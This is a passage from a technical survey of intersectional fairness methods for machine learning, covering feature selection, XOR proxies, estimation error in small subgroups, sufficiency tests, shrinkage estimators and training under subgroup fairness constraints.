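The sensitive variable in these formulas can have any number of values, so it could combine race and gender. Gender would then no longer be a candidate feature, and the other four scores would change. For any set of features, adding an attribute to S can raise the discrimination score but never lower it, because none of the score's three factors can fall. The accuracy score, like the relevance test, can move in either direction.

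The joint score can detect the XOR proxy. Suppose the outcome matches the proxy for three-quarters of people in each subgroup. The proxy's discrimination score is then zero for race alone and for sex alone, but about 0.15 for the pair. Khodadadian and colleagues also assume faithfulness, but only to interpret the scores in terms of a causal graph, and the formulas work without it.

A more serious weakness is that the score is zero whenever the feature gives no information about S once the outcome is known. The researchers chose this property deliberately and relate it to equalised odds. In the earlier example, recruiters rejected every Black woman and nobody else, and some CVs had an entry for a historically Black sorority. Every rejected applicant is a Black woman, so the entry gives no information about race or sex among them. It gives none among accepted applicants either, because none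 of them has it. Taken alone, the entry therefore has a discrimination score of zero for race, for sex and for both together. Analysing race and sex jointly cannot correct this, because the score is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were fair.

### Searching through subsets of features

The methods so far examine the data without training the final model. A *wrapper* method instead chooses a subset of features, trains a model on it, measures the result and then tries another subset. Fourteen features have 16,383 possible subsets, and each extra feature doubles the number, so wrappers usually search only some of them.

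Brookhouse and Freitas, in *Fair Feature Selection with a Lexicographic Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm*, select features with a search modelled on evolution. Each candidate is a string of ones and zeros that records which features it includes. The algorithm repeatedly mixes successful candidates and flips a few digits at random. When it compares two candidates, it chooses the more accurate one. If their accuracy is almost equal, it compares them on four measures of fairness, including the gaps in favourable predictions and in false negatives. Since no one measure is clearly the most important, it tries all 24 orders of priority and chooses the candidate that wins under more of them.

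The table shows the results for a random forest on the 1994 census data, with all features and with only the selected ones. Accuracy in the table is the geometric mean of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The false-negative gap is the same as the equal-opportunity gap.

| Sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
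| Age | 76.0% → 64.8% | 24.4 → 15.2 | 35.8 → 8.1 |
| Race | 76.3% → 74.1% | 10.5 → 6.4 | 10.0 → 1.0 |
| Sex | 76.2% → 74.2% | 18.5 → 15.0 | 8.9 → 5.8 |

Across all their datasets, Brookhouse and Freitas found no significant difference in accuracy, but a loss of 11 points for age is large for a method that puts accuracy first.

Each row comes from a separate search for one sensitive attribute. The three searches may select different features, and the method has no rule for combining their results. A joint version would be simple to build, because the sensitive attribute affects only the scoring. The algorithm could score each candidate on the largest gap between any two subgroups. Brookhouse and Freitas describe a related method, by La Cava and Moore, that already compares the error rates of many subgroups with the overall rate, but it constructs new features instead of selecting existing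 ones.

A wrapper would penalise an XOR proxy if the model used it in a way that widened the subgroup gap, whatever the causal graph. But the wrapper selects features for one kind of model, and another model trained on the same features might use them differently.

### Choosing features by what group membership adds

Rudoler and colleagues also propose judging a whole set of features by I(Y;G|X), their measure of what group membership G adds to the features X in predicting the outcome Y. They tested this in a simulation with 30 features, of which five influenced both group membership and the outcome, eight influenced only the outcome, and 17 were noise. The true value of I(Y;G|X) was zero only when X included all five features that influenced both, and the estimates changed as they added these features one at a time.

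With all five included and 5,000 observations, their estimates were too high by only 0.0006 on average. However, a test intended to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gave them in 9 percent of 200 simulations. The usual theory for such tests does not apply when the true value is exactly zero, the case an engineer would most want to confirm.

The criterion also favours features that the other methods would remove. The five shared influences are all proxies for the group, and SeqSel would drop them unless the engineer had declared them admissible. Adding them brings I(Y;G|X) to zero because the features then contain everything about the group that matters for the outcome. Adding group membership itself would have the same effect.

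Rudoler and colleagues assume two groups and leave extensions to future work. For two attributes A and B, the chain rule gives

I(Y;A,B|X) = I(Y;A|X) + I(Y;B|X,A).

As with the proxy test, a set of features that passes the joint check for race and sex therefore also passes the separate check for each.

### What happens when engineers ignore fairness

Most feature selection does not consider sensitive attributes. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how common selection tools affect equal opportunity in six datasets. These tools rank features by how strongly each is related to the outcome. SelectKBest keeps a fixed number of features, at least half in this study, and SelectPercentile keeps the top 10 percent, which is about one feature in the smaller datasets.

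Monjezi and colleagues tested whether the effect on fairness would hold under small changes in how the data were generated. Algorithms that infer causal graphs often cannot determine the direction of an arrow, such as whether gender influences occupation or the reverse. The researchers tried the possible directions, generated artificial "neighbour" datasets from each, and searched for pairs of datasets in which the same practice had very different effects on fairness.

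The table gives the change in the equal-opportunity gap, in percentage points, for four of the datasets. A positive number means the gap widened. The ranges are for logistic regression on the two most divergent neighbours the search found.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | SelectKBest, original data | SelectKBest, neighbours | Dropping the attribute, original data | Dropping the attribute, neighbours |
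|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | +5 | −4 to +6 | −5 | −12 to −2 |
| Law school, sex | +2 | −3 to +5 | −3 | −10 to −4 |
| Student grades, sex | −2 | −2 to +1 | −2 | −5 to −2 |
| Heart disease, sex | +4 | −14 to +10 | +5 | −55 to −18 |

The paper's text and its main table disagree on the other two datasets, the 1994 census data and a bank's marketing data. For example, SelectPercentile widens the gap in one neighbour of the bank data by 15 points according to the text, but by 96 according to the table.

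On the original data, SelectKBest widened the gap in four of the six datasets, left it unchanged in one and narrowed it in one. This broadly agrees with earlier studies cited by Monjezi and colleagues, which found that using fewer features often makes a model less fair. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with SFCF. However, SFCF removes proxies, while SelectKBest may keep a proxy because it predicts the outcome well.

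The ranges for the neighbours are harder to interpret. They come from a search for extreme cases, so they show what could happen rather than what usually happens. The heart data contain only 297 people, and fewer than a fifth of the artificial records generated for them were close enough to the real ones to pass the researchers' check. The choice of model also matters. With a decision tree, SelectKBest changed the gap in the heart data by no more than one point.

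Each dataset again has one sensitive attribute with two values, but the results suggest caution in intersectional work. If reversing one causal arrow can change whether a practice helps or harms, a list of features dropped from a single dataset, like the one in the census experiment, may not hold for a slightly different population.

### Removing race and sex from learned representations

Neural networks usually turn their inputs into a *representation* rather than selecting columns. The representation is a list of numbers from which the final layer makes its prediction, and removing information about race and sex from it is the counterpart of dropping proxies. If the representation is independent of race and sex jointly, every predictor that uses only the representation satisfies demographic parity for every subgroup. Independence from each attribute separately is not enough, because a predictor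 can still produce the checkerboard, in which selection rates differ between subgroups but not between races or between sexes.

Some methods edit an existing representation so that no linear formula can recover the sensitive attribute. Whether they remove the XOR pattern depends on how the engineer labels people. The pattern has zero correlation with either a race column or a sex column, so a method that uses those two columns leaves it in place. It correlates with an indicator for Black women, so a method that uses the four subgroups as labels can remove it.

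*Deep Fair Learning* avoids this dependence on linear formulas. Its training objective adds a penalty for the *distance covariance* between the representation R and the sensitive attributes S. For two random people, (R, S) and (R′, S′), and a third person's attributes S″, this is

E[|R − R′| |S − S′|] − 2E[|R − R′| |S − S″|] + E|R − R′| × E|S − S′|.

The penalty is positive if people with similar sensitive attributes S tend to have similar representations R, and it is zero only if R and S are fully independent. S can be a vector, so the penalty can cover race and sex together.

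Suppose race and sex are independent coin flips coded as 0 and 1, and the representation is their XOR, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Its distance covariance is zero with race alone and with sex alone, so separate penalties for race and sex would not discourage this pattern. Its distance covariance with the pair is about 0.07, compared with about 0.18 for a representation that copies race. The joint penalty therefore detects the XOR pattern but penalizes it less than copying race.

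There is therefore a clear mathematical reason to remove the attributes jointly, but the main results of *Deep Fair Learning* do not measure the benefit. Its method ranks first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons with other methods on accuracy and fairness, but none of these comparisons includes a version of the method that removes each attribute separately.

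## Errors of estimation in small subgroups

An audit of intersectional subgroups soon runs short of data. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the subgroups that a European audit might have to cover. Even without age, three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities make 2,592 combinations. A sample of 100,000 people would include about 39 people per combination on average, and far fewer in the rare ones.

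Estimation errors become a problem well before there are thousands of subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. The sample includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80 and only six are both Hispanic and over 80. Dividing the patients by race, age band and sex produces 32 subgroups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 patients.

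Measuring equal opportunity takes even more data, because it uses only people whose true outcome is favourable. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a training set of 4,522 people from *Adult*, a dataset drawn from the 1994 census. They fall into 228 subgroups, and the average subgroup has 20 people, of whom only five have high incomes.

Auditors often leave out small subgroups or merge them into an "other" category, which some audit rules allow. This makes the numbers more reliable, but the audit provides no information about the people in those subgroups.

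### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a lender's true approval rate is 30 percent in every group. In a sample of n people from one group, the measured rate varies around 30 percent with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / n). An auditor who compares the highest measured rate with the lowest will therefore find a gap, even though the true rates are equal. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

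| Number of groups | People in each | Standard error of each rate | Average gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 500 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 6.5 | 24 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The first and fourth rows could describe the same 1,000 people. Dividing them into twenty groups instead of two raises the average gap from about 2 points to about 24, even though the lender treats everyone alike. The gap grows partly because the groups are smaller and partly because there are more of them, since the highest and lowest of twenty noisy rates are further apart than two noisy rates are. The auditor would need 100,000 people to bring the gap for twenty groups back to about 2 points.

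Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual summaries of group differences all have this upward bias. For the variance of the rates across groups, they give its exact size:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In an example with twenty groups of 50 and no true variance between groups, the expected measured variance is 0.0042, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Estimating the variance due to sampling error and subtracting it from the measured variance corrects for this.

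Confidence intervals need a further correction. Analysts often calculate them by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the original sample and repeating the measurement on each. The original rates already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds more, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second term to remove the added noise. In their analysis of the Adult data, uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected estimate did not. The corrected variance measures how much groups differ overall but does not identify the worst-off group.

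*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proposes a weaker standard because testing the largest gap over many groups takes a lot of data. The standard uses conditional value-at-risk, which in finance is the average of the worst losses, and applies it to fairness gaps. With a suitable sampling plan, the sample size the test needs does not depend on the number of groups. However, less extreme gaps can dilute a very large gap in one subgroup.

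### Zero counts and multiple tests

Ratio measures have the additional problem that if a group has no approved applicants, the ratio between the highest and lowest approval rates is infinite unless the auditor smooths the counts. This can happen by chance in small groups. If the true approval rate is 30 percent, a group of ten has about a 3 percent chance of containing no approved applicants. With twenty such groups, the chance that at least one has none is 44 percent.

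Differences between rates stay finite, but their standard errors can be badly wrong. If a lender rejects both members of a group of two, the measured approval rate p is 0 and the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 0, even though two decisions are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests twenty fairly treated groups separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. This stricter threshold makes real disparities harder to detect. Suppose a lender approves 30 percent of applicants overall but only 20 percent in one group, and the auditor has data on 50 people from that group. A single test would detect the disparity about 31 percent of the time. With the correction for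 twenty tests, that falls to about 5 percent.

### How a useful feature can fail the relevance test

The relevance test for features has the same difficulty. For categorical data, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists the G-test as one of the two most common choices. The analyst divides the data into cells, one for each combination of the sensitive attributes, and calculates

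G² = 2 × Σ n(x,y,s) × ln[n(x,y,s) × n(s) / (n(x,s) × n(y,s))],

where n(x,y,s) is the number of people in cell s with feature value x and outcome y, and the other counts are totals within the cell. G² is about 1.39 times the sample size times the estimated I(Y;X|S) in bits. If the feature is irrelevant, G² is still above zero by chance, by about 1 per cell when X and Y are both yes-or-no variables. The value needed for significance therefore rises with the number of cells.

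Suppose half the people in every cell have a certain feature, and having it raises the chance of a good outcome from 45 to 55 percent. In a sample of 1,000, this effect adds about 10 to G², however many cells there are. The table assumes cells of equal size and a test at the 5 percent level.

| Conditioned on | Cells | People per cell | G² needed | Chance of detecting relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
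| Nothing | 1 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 89% |
| Sex | 2 | 500 | 6.0 | 81% |
| Race (five categories) | 5 | 200 | 11.1 | 68% |
| Race and sex | 10 | 100 | 18.3 | 54% |
| Race, sex and four age bands | 40 | 25 | 55.8 | 28% |

An engineer who keeps only features that pass the test would drop this one 19 percent of the time given sex, 32 percent given race and 46 percent given both. The feature is equally relevant in every row. If it were dropped only when conditioning on both attributes, the engineer might conclude that it was entangled with race and sex, when the cause was a lack of data. DifFOCI does not use this test, but a lack of data could also explain why it dropped three extra features in the census experiment.

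With enough cells, the test can become useless. For yes-or-no variables and 1,000 people, G² cannot exceed 1,386 even if the feature predicts the outcome perfectly, but with 2,592 cells the test requires a value of about 2,710. Similarly, *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (2023) proves that the power of the G-test and the similar chi-squared test can tend to zero when most cells are empty, because empty cells still raise the threshold. A partial remedy is to shuffle the feature's values among people in the same cell many times, recalculate G² each time, and compare the original G² with the recalculated values. Empty cells then no longer affect the threshold.

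Low power has the opposite effect on a proxy test. The engineer removes a feature only if there is evidence that it is related to race and sex, so a weak test leaves proxies in the feature set. SeqSel, for example, would keep more proxies by mistake if the sensitive attributes formed many small subgroups. Algorithms that build a set of features step by step can also make lasting errors. According to the survey of conditional independence tests, a missed relationship in an early test can permanently exclude a relevant variable in one such algorithm, Grow-Shrink.

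An engineer can recover most of the lost power by assuming that the feature works in the same direction in every subgroup. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test adds up the relationship across cells and makes one comparison, so its threshold does not rise. In the example with forty cells, it would detect the feature nearly 90 percent of the time. But it could miss a feature that has opposite effects in different subgroups, since the effects would cancel in the sum.

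### The small-group dilemma

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small groups create a moral problem as well as a statistical one. A measure that takes every group's rate at face value becomes meaningless when groups are tiny. In a group of one, a model's accuracy is either 0 or 100 percent. Yet a measure that makes allowance for small numbers may lower the standard for the people it is supposed to protect. They propose three requirements for a measure of intersectional fairness:

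- **Minimal justice:** the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.
- **Consistent conceptualization:** the measure must apply one idea of fairness throughout, without exceptions.
- **Incentive compatibility:** nobody should be able to improve the score by collecting less data or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

The size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues fails the first requirement, and Foulds and colleagues made a similar objection. With a tolerance of 0.01, the measure gives no protection to a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population.

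Himmelreich and colleagues argue that it also fails the third. Suppose a model is right for 15 percent of a minority and 85 percent of people overall. If the minority is 1 percent of the data, the weighted violation is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more data on the minority until it is 20 percent of the sample, and both accuracies stay the same, the violation rises to 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014). The auditor therefore has a reason not to collect that data. This objection is weaker than the first, because the measure is defined by a group's share of the population. An auditor who samples extra people from a minority can reweight the data to restore the true share, which removes the incentive.

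Molina and Loiseau's measure fails the second requirement because it exempts a small share of cases from its equality condition. The ratio measure of Foulds and colleagues has no such exemption, but it still depends on noisy rates.

### Testing whether every group has enough

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest replacing equality with *sufficiency*, the view in political philosophy that what matters is whether everyone has enough. An auditor sets a minimum accuracy c, or a minimum for some other measure of performance, and tests whether every group reaches it. There are two versions. The optimist presumes that the model is fair and rejects it only if some group is clearly below c. The pessimist presumes that it is unfair and accepts it only if every group is clearly above c. Both use the interval

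m(G) ± 1.64 × √(m(G) × (1 − m(G)) / n),

where m(G) is the measured accuracy in group G and n is the group's size. The optimist compares c with the upper end, and the pessimist with the lower end. Here are the results for a required accuracy of 70 percent:

| People in the group | Measured accuracy | Interval | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 57.5% to 62.5% | Fail | Fail |
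| 25 | 60% | 43.9% to 76.1% | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 80% | 77.9% to 82.1% | Pass | Pass |
| 25 | 80% | 66.9% to 93.1% | Pass | Fail |

For small groups, the result depends mostly on whether the test requires evidence of fairness or evidence of unfairness. Under either test, the highest c at which every group still passes is a score for the whole model.

The paper largely leaves open the problem of multiple tests, which affects the two versions differently. The optimist rejects a model if any group fails, so each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. The pessimist accepts a model only if all groups pass. A model with a group below the standard can pass only if that group's test is wrong, so the risk of wrongly accepting it stays at 5 percent without any correction.

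Himmelreich and colleagues then checked whether their scores would discourage data collection. In theory the optimist's score could, because more data might show that a group is below the standard. They trained boosted decision trees on twenty datasets from an IBM software library and dropped two on which the models made no errors. For each of the other 18, they found the *critical subgroup*, the one that determined the score, and retrained the models with 10 percent of its records, then 20 percent, and so on up to all of them. Both scores tended to rise as the subgroup's data increased, probably because the models learned to predict it better. This is mildly reassuring about the optimist's score, but an auditor who collects data only to test a finished model still has an incentive not to collect more. The accuracies are also too high, because each model had trained on about two-thirds of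 the records used to score it.

A more serious weakness lies in which subgroups determine the scores. In the Adult data, the optimist's score depended on 4,256 white men in their fifties, and smaller groups had such wide intervals that they hardly affected it. The pessimist's score depended on ten men in their sixties in the racial category "other". In another dataset, it depended on one Hawaiian girl, for whom two of three models were right, and the lower end of the interval was −11 percent.

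The interval also has zero width when the predictions for a group are all right or all wrong, so three correct predictions out of three would give an accuracy of 100 percent with no margin of error. With an exact calculation, a pessimist who required 90 percent accuracy would need a group of at least 29 people, all correctly classified. Himmelreich and colleagues call their metrics illustrations, and these results support that description.

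### The case against replacing equality

One clear advantage of sufficiency is that a company cannot pass the test by making its model worse for the groups it serves best, as it can with equal accuracy.

A model can pass a minimum-accuracy test even when its accuracy differs greatly between groups. In the 2018 audit of face analysis, Microsoft's service classified every lighter-skinned man correctly but only 79.2 percent of darker-skinned women. The audit included about 270 of these women, enough that even a test using a cautious, low estimate of the service's accuracy for them would certify it at a standard of 75 percent. The result depends on the chosen standard, and a company would presumably prefer a low one.

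Sufficiency also suits some measures better than others. It makes sense to require a medical test to be at least 90 percent accurate for everyone. But there is no obvious minimum approval rate for loans, and when jobs are scarce, one group's chances matter mainly in comparison with another's.

The statistical argument also does not require changing the criterion from equality to sufficiency. Rates are hard to estimate in small groups, which is a reason to use tests and intervals instead of bare rates, but an auditor can test for equality just as well as for sufficiency.

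### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep equality as the standard. They compare each subgroup's rate of favourable predictions with the rate among everyone else. They first count four sets of people: those with favourable and unfavourable predictions, inside and outside the subgroup.

If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a large-sample approximation, the *Wald test*. The 95 percent interval for the gap is

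(p − q) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m),

where p is the rate among the n people in the subgroup and q is the rate among the m people outside it. If the interval excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

If any count is below 30, the procedure uses Bayesian inference. It adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts as a neutral starting assumption. It then draws many sets of plausible rates from the resulting Dirichlet probability distribution, calculates the gap for each set, and takes the middle 95 percent of the gaps as the interval. The table compares the two methods for a model trained on the Adult data to predict high incomes, with gaps in percentage points.

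| Subgroup | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The large-sample method gives a very narrow interval for the two girls because the model predicted a low income for both. Bootstrapping gives the same wrong interval, since resampling two low predictions can only produce low predictions. The Bayesian interval is appropriately wide. For the two larger groups, the methods give nearly the same intervals.

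The exact cut-off matters little between 10 and 1,000. Over 20 random splits of the Adult data, the procedure reported between 1,096 and 1,098 violations with any tested cut-off in that range, compared with 1,159 with a cut-off of 1. With a cut-off of 1,000, the Bayesian method handles most subgroups, so an auditor could apparently use that method for all of them.

Both methods assume that people in the sample are independent of one another. The Bayesian method also assumes a starting distribution, which strongly influences the estimates for the smallest groups. With the imaginary people included, the estimated rate is 50 percent before any data arrive. After both girls receive low predictions, the average estimate for their group is still 25 percent, above the rate of about 20 percent for everyone else. When favourable outcomes are rare, this assumption makes it harder to detect that a small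 group is at a disadvantage.

Some subgroups are too small for any result to count as evidence of a disadvantage. If a model rejects 90 percent of the population, the test cannot report a disadvantage in a subgroup of fewer than 35 members, even if the model rejects all of them. If the model rejects half the population, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the smallest disparity an auditor can detect at a given group size as the resolution limit of fairness.

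This is useful for planning an audit because it shows how many people to sample from each subgroup. But finding "no violation" in a small group is weak evidence of fairness, because the procedure is biased towards that result, as the optimist's test is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses significance tests of this kind to decide which disparities a model should correct during training, so a real disparity in a small subgroup may go uncorrected. The published procedure also tests each subgroup at a fixed level, which leaves the auditor to correct for multiple tests.

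### Borrowing strength across subgroups

An auditor who needs an estimate for six Hispanic women over 80 can also use data on other patients. Herlihy and colleagues do this with structured regression. They first calculate the ordinary rate Zₐ for each subgroup a, then fit a model in which the true rate is a sum of effects:

rate = overall level + effect of race + effect of age + effect of sex + effect of this particular subgroup.

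The model can also include averages of other variables, such as how often a group's patients were in hospital the year before. The fit minimises

Σ (nₐ / σ²) × (predicted rateₐ − Zₐ)² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of all effects),

where nₐ is the size of the subgroup and σ² is a common variance estimated from all the data. The first part favours predictions close to the measured rates, especially in large groups. The second part, known as the *lasso* penalty, pulls effects towards zero and sets many of them to exactly zero. If λ is zero, the model returns the measured rates unchanged. If λ is very large, it predicts the same rate for everyone. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on data withheld from the fit.

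One test of structured regression used hospital records of diabetes patients and a model that refers the 20 percent of patients at highest risk of readmission to extra care. The full set of 73,988 admissions provided the true values for judging estimates from 20 samples of 5,000 admissions each. For six measures, including the referral rate and the false negative rate, structured regression was much more accurate than calculating each subgroup's rate separately. The improvement was greatest in subgroups with 25 or fewer members.

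Two older and simpler methods, the James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, did almost as well as structured regression. The James–Stein estimator moves every group's rate towards the overall average by the same proportion, while empirical Bayes moves the rates of small groups further than those of large ones. Structured regression tended to be best for small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for large ones. Much of the benefit therefore comes from shrinking noisy rates, whatever the method.

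The penalty biases the estimates by design, so their confidence intervals have to be computed differently. Herlihy and colleagues use the lasso to select effects, refit the model with a penalty only on the effects it did not select, and repeat this on data with resampled errors. The resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They were up to 20 percent narrower than ordinary intervals, which is a modest improvement, but the interval for a subgroup of six is still wide.

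The researchers also use *goodness-of-fit tests*, which check whether adding terms to a regression improves it by more than chance would. Adding race, age and sex improved the fit for the referral rate, the false positive rate and accuracy, even when the model already included the patients' medical history. It did not improve the fit for the false negative rate (p = 0.735), which Herlihy and colleagues attribute to a shortage of data and not to equal treatment. Equal opportunity compares false negative rates, so a sample of 5,000 was too small to assess it. The published tests on these data did not include interactions between race, age and sex, so they do not show whether the disadvantages merely add up.

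### When borrowing hides a real interaction

Structured regression gives each subgroup a term of its own, so it does not assume that effects are purely additive. But the penalty makes it hard for a small subgroup's term to differ from zero. With the other effects held fixed, the lasso shrinks a subgroup's own deviation toward zero by λσ²/(2nₐ), and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. For a group one-tenth the size, this shrinkage is ten times as large, but the standard error is only about three times as large.

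*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method that shrinks estimates more gently. It treats the overall level, the effects of single attributes and the remaining deviation of each subgroup as draws from normal distributions, and estimates from the data how widely each kind of effect varies. If subgroup deviations have standard deviation τ and the other effects are known, the method multiplies a measured deviation by τ²/(τ² + σ²/nₐ).

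Suppose a model's error rate for Black women is 20 percentage points higher than the separate effects of race and sex predict, and the sample shows exactly the same excess. The table gives each method's estimate of this excess in percentage points, with σ² at 0.21, τ at 5 points, and a λ that lowers the estimate by 1 point in a group of 600.

| Black women in the sample | Structured regression | SureMap |
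|---|---|---|
| 600 | 19 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.3 |

In the smallest group, nearly all of a severe disparity disappears from the estimate. Borrowing strength works well when most subgroups are roughly what their separate attributes would predict, and it reduces the average error across subgroups. It works worst for a small subgroup that differs sharply from that pattern, the kind intersectional analysis is meant to find. The checkerboard lender is an extreme example because its disparity appears only in the subgroup terms.

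Khodak and colleagues found that SureMap was more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes and Adult data, again mostly in small groups. On data from US states, most of the gain came from the overall level and the single-attribute effects, and adding terms for pairs of attributes made the single-state estimates slightly worse. They warn that shrinkage biases the estimates towards less disparity, so an auditor who reads only the estimates may be too optimistic.

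A goodness-of-fit test checks for interactions directly, but it needs a lot of data. With four subgroups of equal size, the standard error of a race-by-sex interaction is twice that of the difference between the races, so detecting an interaction as large as that difference takes four times as many people.

Subgroup size also has to be counted in people, not records. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of Black and white speakers. When they treated each recording as independent, they found evidence of an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, or about 26 per subgroup, and a system that transcribes someone poorly once will probably do so again. When they averaged each speaker's recordings, race and gender still had separate effects, but there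 was no longer evidence of an interaction, though they note that one may still exist.

These tests can also find interactions that do not exist. Herlihy and colleagues tried them on artificial outcomes that depended only on the average number of diagnoses in each subgroup. The test for an interaction between age and race was still highly significant, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000, possibly because the outcomes contained very little noise and the regression used each subgroup's sample average instead of its true average. Small errors in the sample averages could then look like differences between subgroups.

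## Training a model under constraints on every subgroup

An engineer can also build the comparison of subgroups into training, by minimising the model's error rate while keeping every subgroup's violation within the tolerance γ. Under the size-weighted measure, a subgroup's violation is its gap from the overall rate multiplied by its share of the population. This is difficult because there can be so many subgroups. If a subgroup may leave some attributes open, as "women" leaves race open, each yes-or-no attribute has three settings, so twenty attributes allow about 3.5 billion subgroups, too many for a program to write out a constraint for each.

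### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues treat training as a game between two algorithms. The *learner* chooses a model, and the *auditor* chooses a subgroup that the model treats unequally. The learner's loss is its error rate plus λ times the size-weighted violation for the chosen subgroup. The learner tries to minimize this total, and the auditor tries to maximize it.

To find a subgroup that violates the constraint, the auditor can give each approved person a score of 1 minus the overall approval rate, and each rejected person a score of 0 minus that rate. A subgroup's violation is the absolute value of its members' total score, divided by the population size. At the checkerboard lender, each of the 100 Black men scores 0.5, so their violation is 50/400 = 0.125. Searching for the subgroup with the largest violation is equivalent to training a classifier to predict the decisions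 from the sensitive attributes.

The learner's move is also ordinary training, but with different penalties for mistakes. Suppose the auditor chooses Black women, who are 10 percent of applicants and get too few loans, and λ is 0.5. Approving a Black woman then subtracts 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 errors from the learner's total, while approving anyone else adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A learner that would otherwise approve everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying lowers that threshold to 27.5 percent for Black women and raises it to 52.5 percent for everyone else.

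The simpler of the two published algorithms repeats these steps:

1. The learner trains a model using the average of the costs from all the auditor's past choices.
2. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, averaged over all the models so far.
3. If that violation is above γ, the costs shift in the subgroup's favour. Otherwise the auditor adds nothing.

The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants may get different decisions. Mixing the models helps because each may violate the constraints for a different subgroup, and these violations can cancel on average.

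This version, *fictitious play*, provably approaches the best fair mixture eventually, but there is no bound on how long that takes. The other algorithm, which adds random noise to the learner's costs, has a bound on its running time, but each step takes more computation. Kearns and colleagues tested fictitious play on data about crime in American communities, with 18 sensitive attributes. They approximately equalised false positive rates across all groups that a weighted sum of those attributes can define, and the models still had useful accuracy.

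Both proofs assume that the auditor always finds the worst subgroup. Kearns and colleagues show that this is as hard as *agnostic learning*, the problem of finding the best rule of a given type when no rule fits the data perfectly. No known efficient algorithm always solves it, even for simple subgroups such as "Black and female and over 60". In practice, the auditor uses a standard method such as linear regression, which often works well but can miss a violation.

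The data requirement is milder, because the sample needed to estimate all the violations grows in proportion to the number of yes-or-no attributes rather than the number of subgroups. This depends on weighting each violation by subgroup size, which makes it an average over the whole population.

### Mixed-integer training

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate search with an exact one. Mixed-integer optimisation handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 1 or 0 for whether a subgroup's definition includes "female". Given enough time, the solver finds the best solution and proves that it is the best.

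Training starts with no fairness constraints. Whenever the solver finds a candidate model, a second search looks for a subgroup whose fairness violation is above γ. If there is one, the program adds a constraint for that subgroup and solves the problem again. Very few constraints are needed. The table gives averages for five prediction tasks on Californian census data.

| Task | Sensitive attributes | Possible subgroups | Constraints added |
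|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 |
| Moving house | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 |
| Public health insurance | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 |

The size weighting explains much of this. The models were trained on 10,000 people, usually with γ set to 0.01, and the constraints covered false positive rates. At that setting, a subgroup could break its constraint only if it contained more than 100 people whose true outcome was unfavourable, and most of the 56 million subgroups contained nobody.

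On the training data, the models kept almost exactly to the limit, with a modest loss of accuracy. On new data, violations were often slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. The guarantee also depends on finishing the search for a violating subgroup. Each search could run for five minutes, which in a separate test was sometimes too short to find the worst subgroup.

In that test, Němeček and colleagues compared their exact search with GerryFair, the software of Kearns and colleagues. When both could use groups defined by weighted sums, the exact search consistently found larger violations, so GerryFair could approve a model that violates GerryFair's own standard. However, groups defined by weighted sums are hard to interpret. In the travel-time data, describing the worst such group took 18 coefficients, while the worst simple subgroup was white women.

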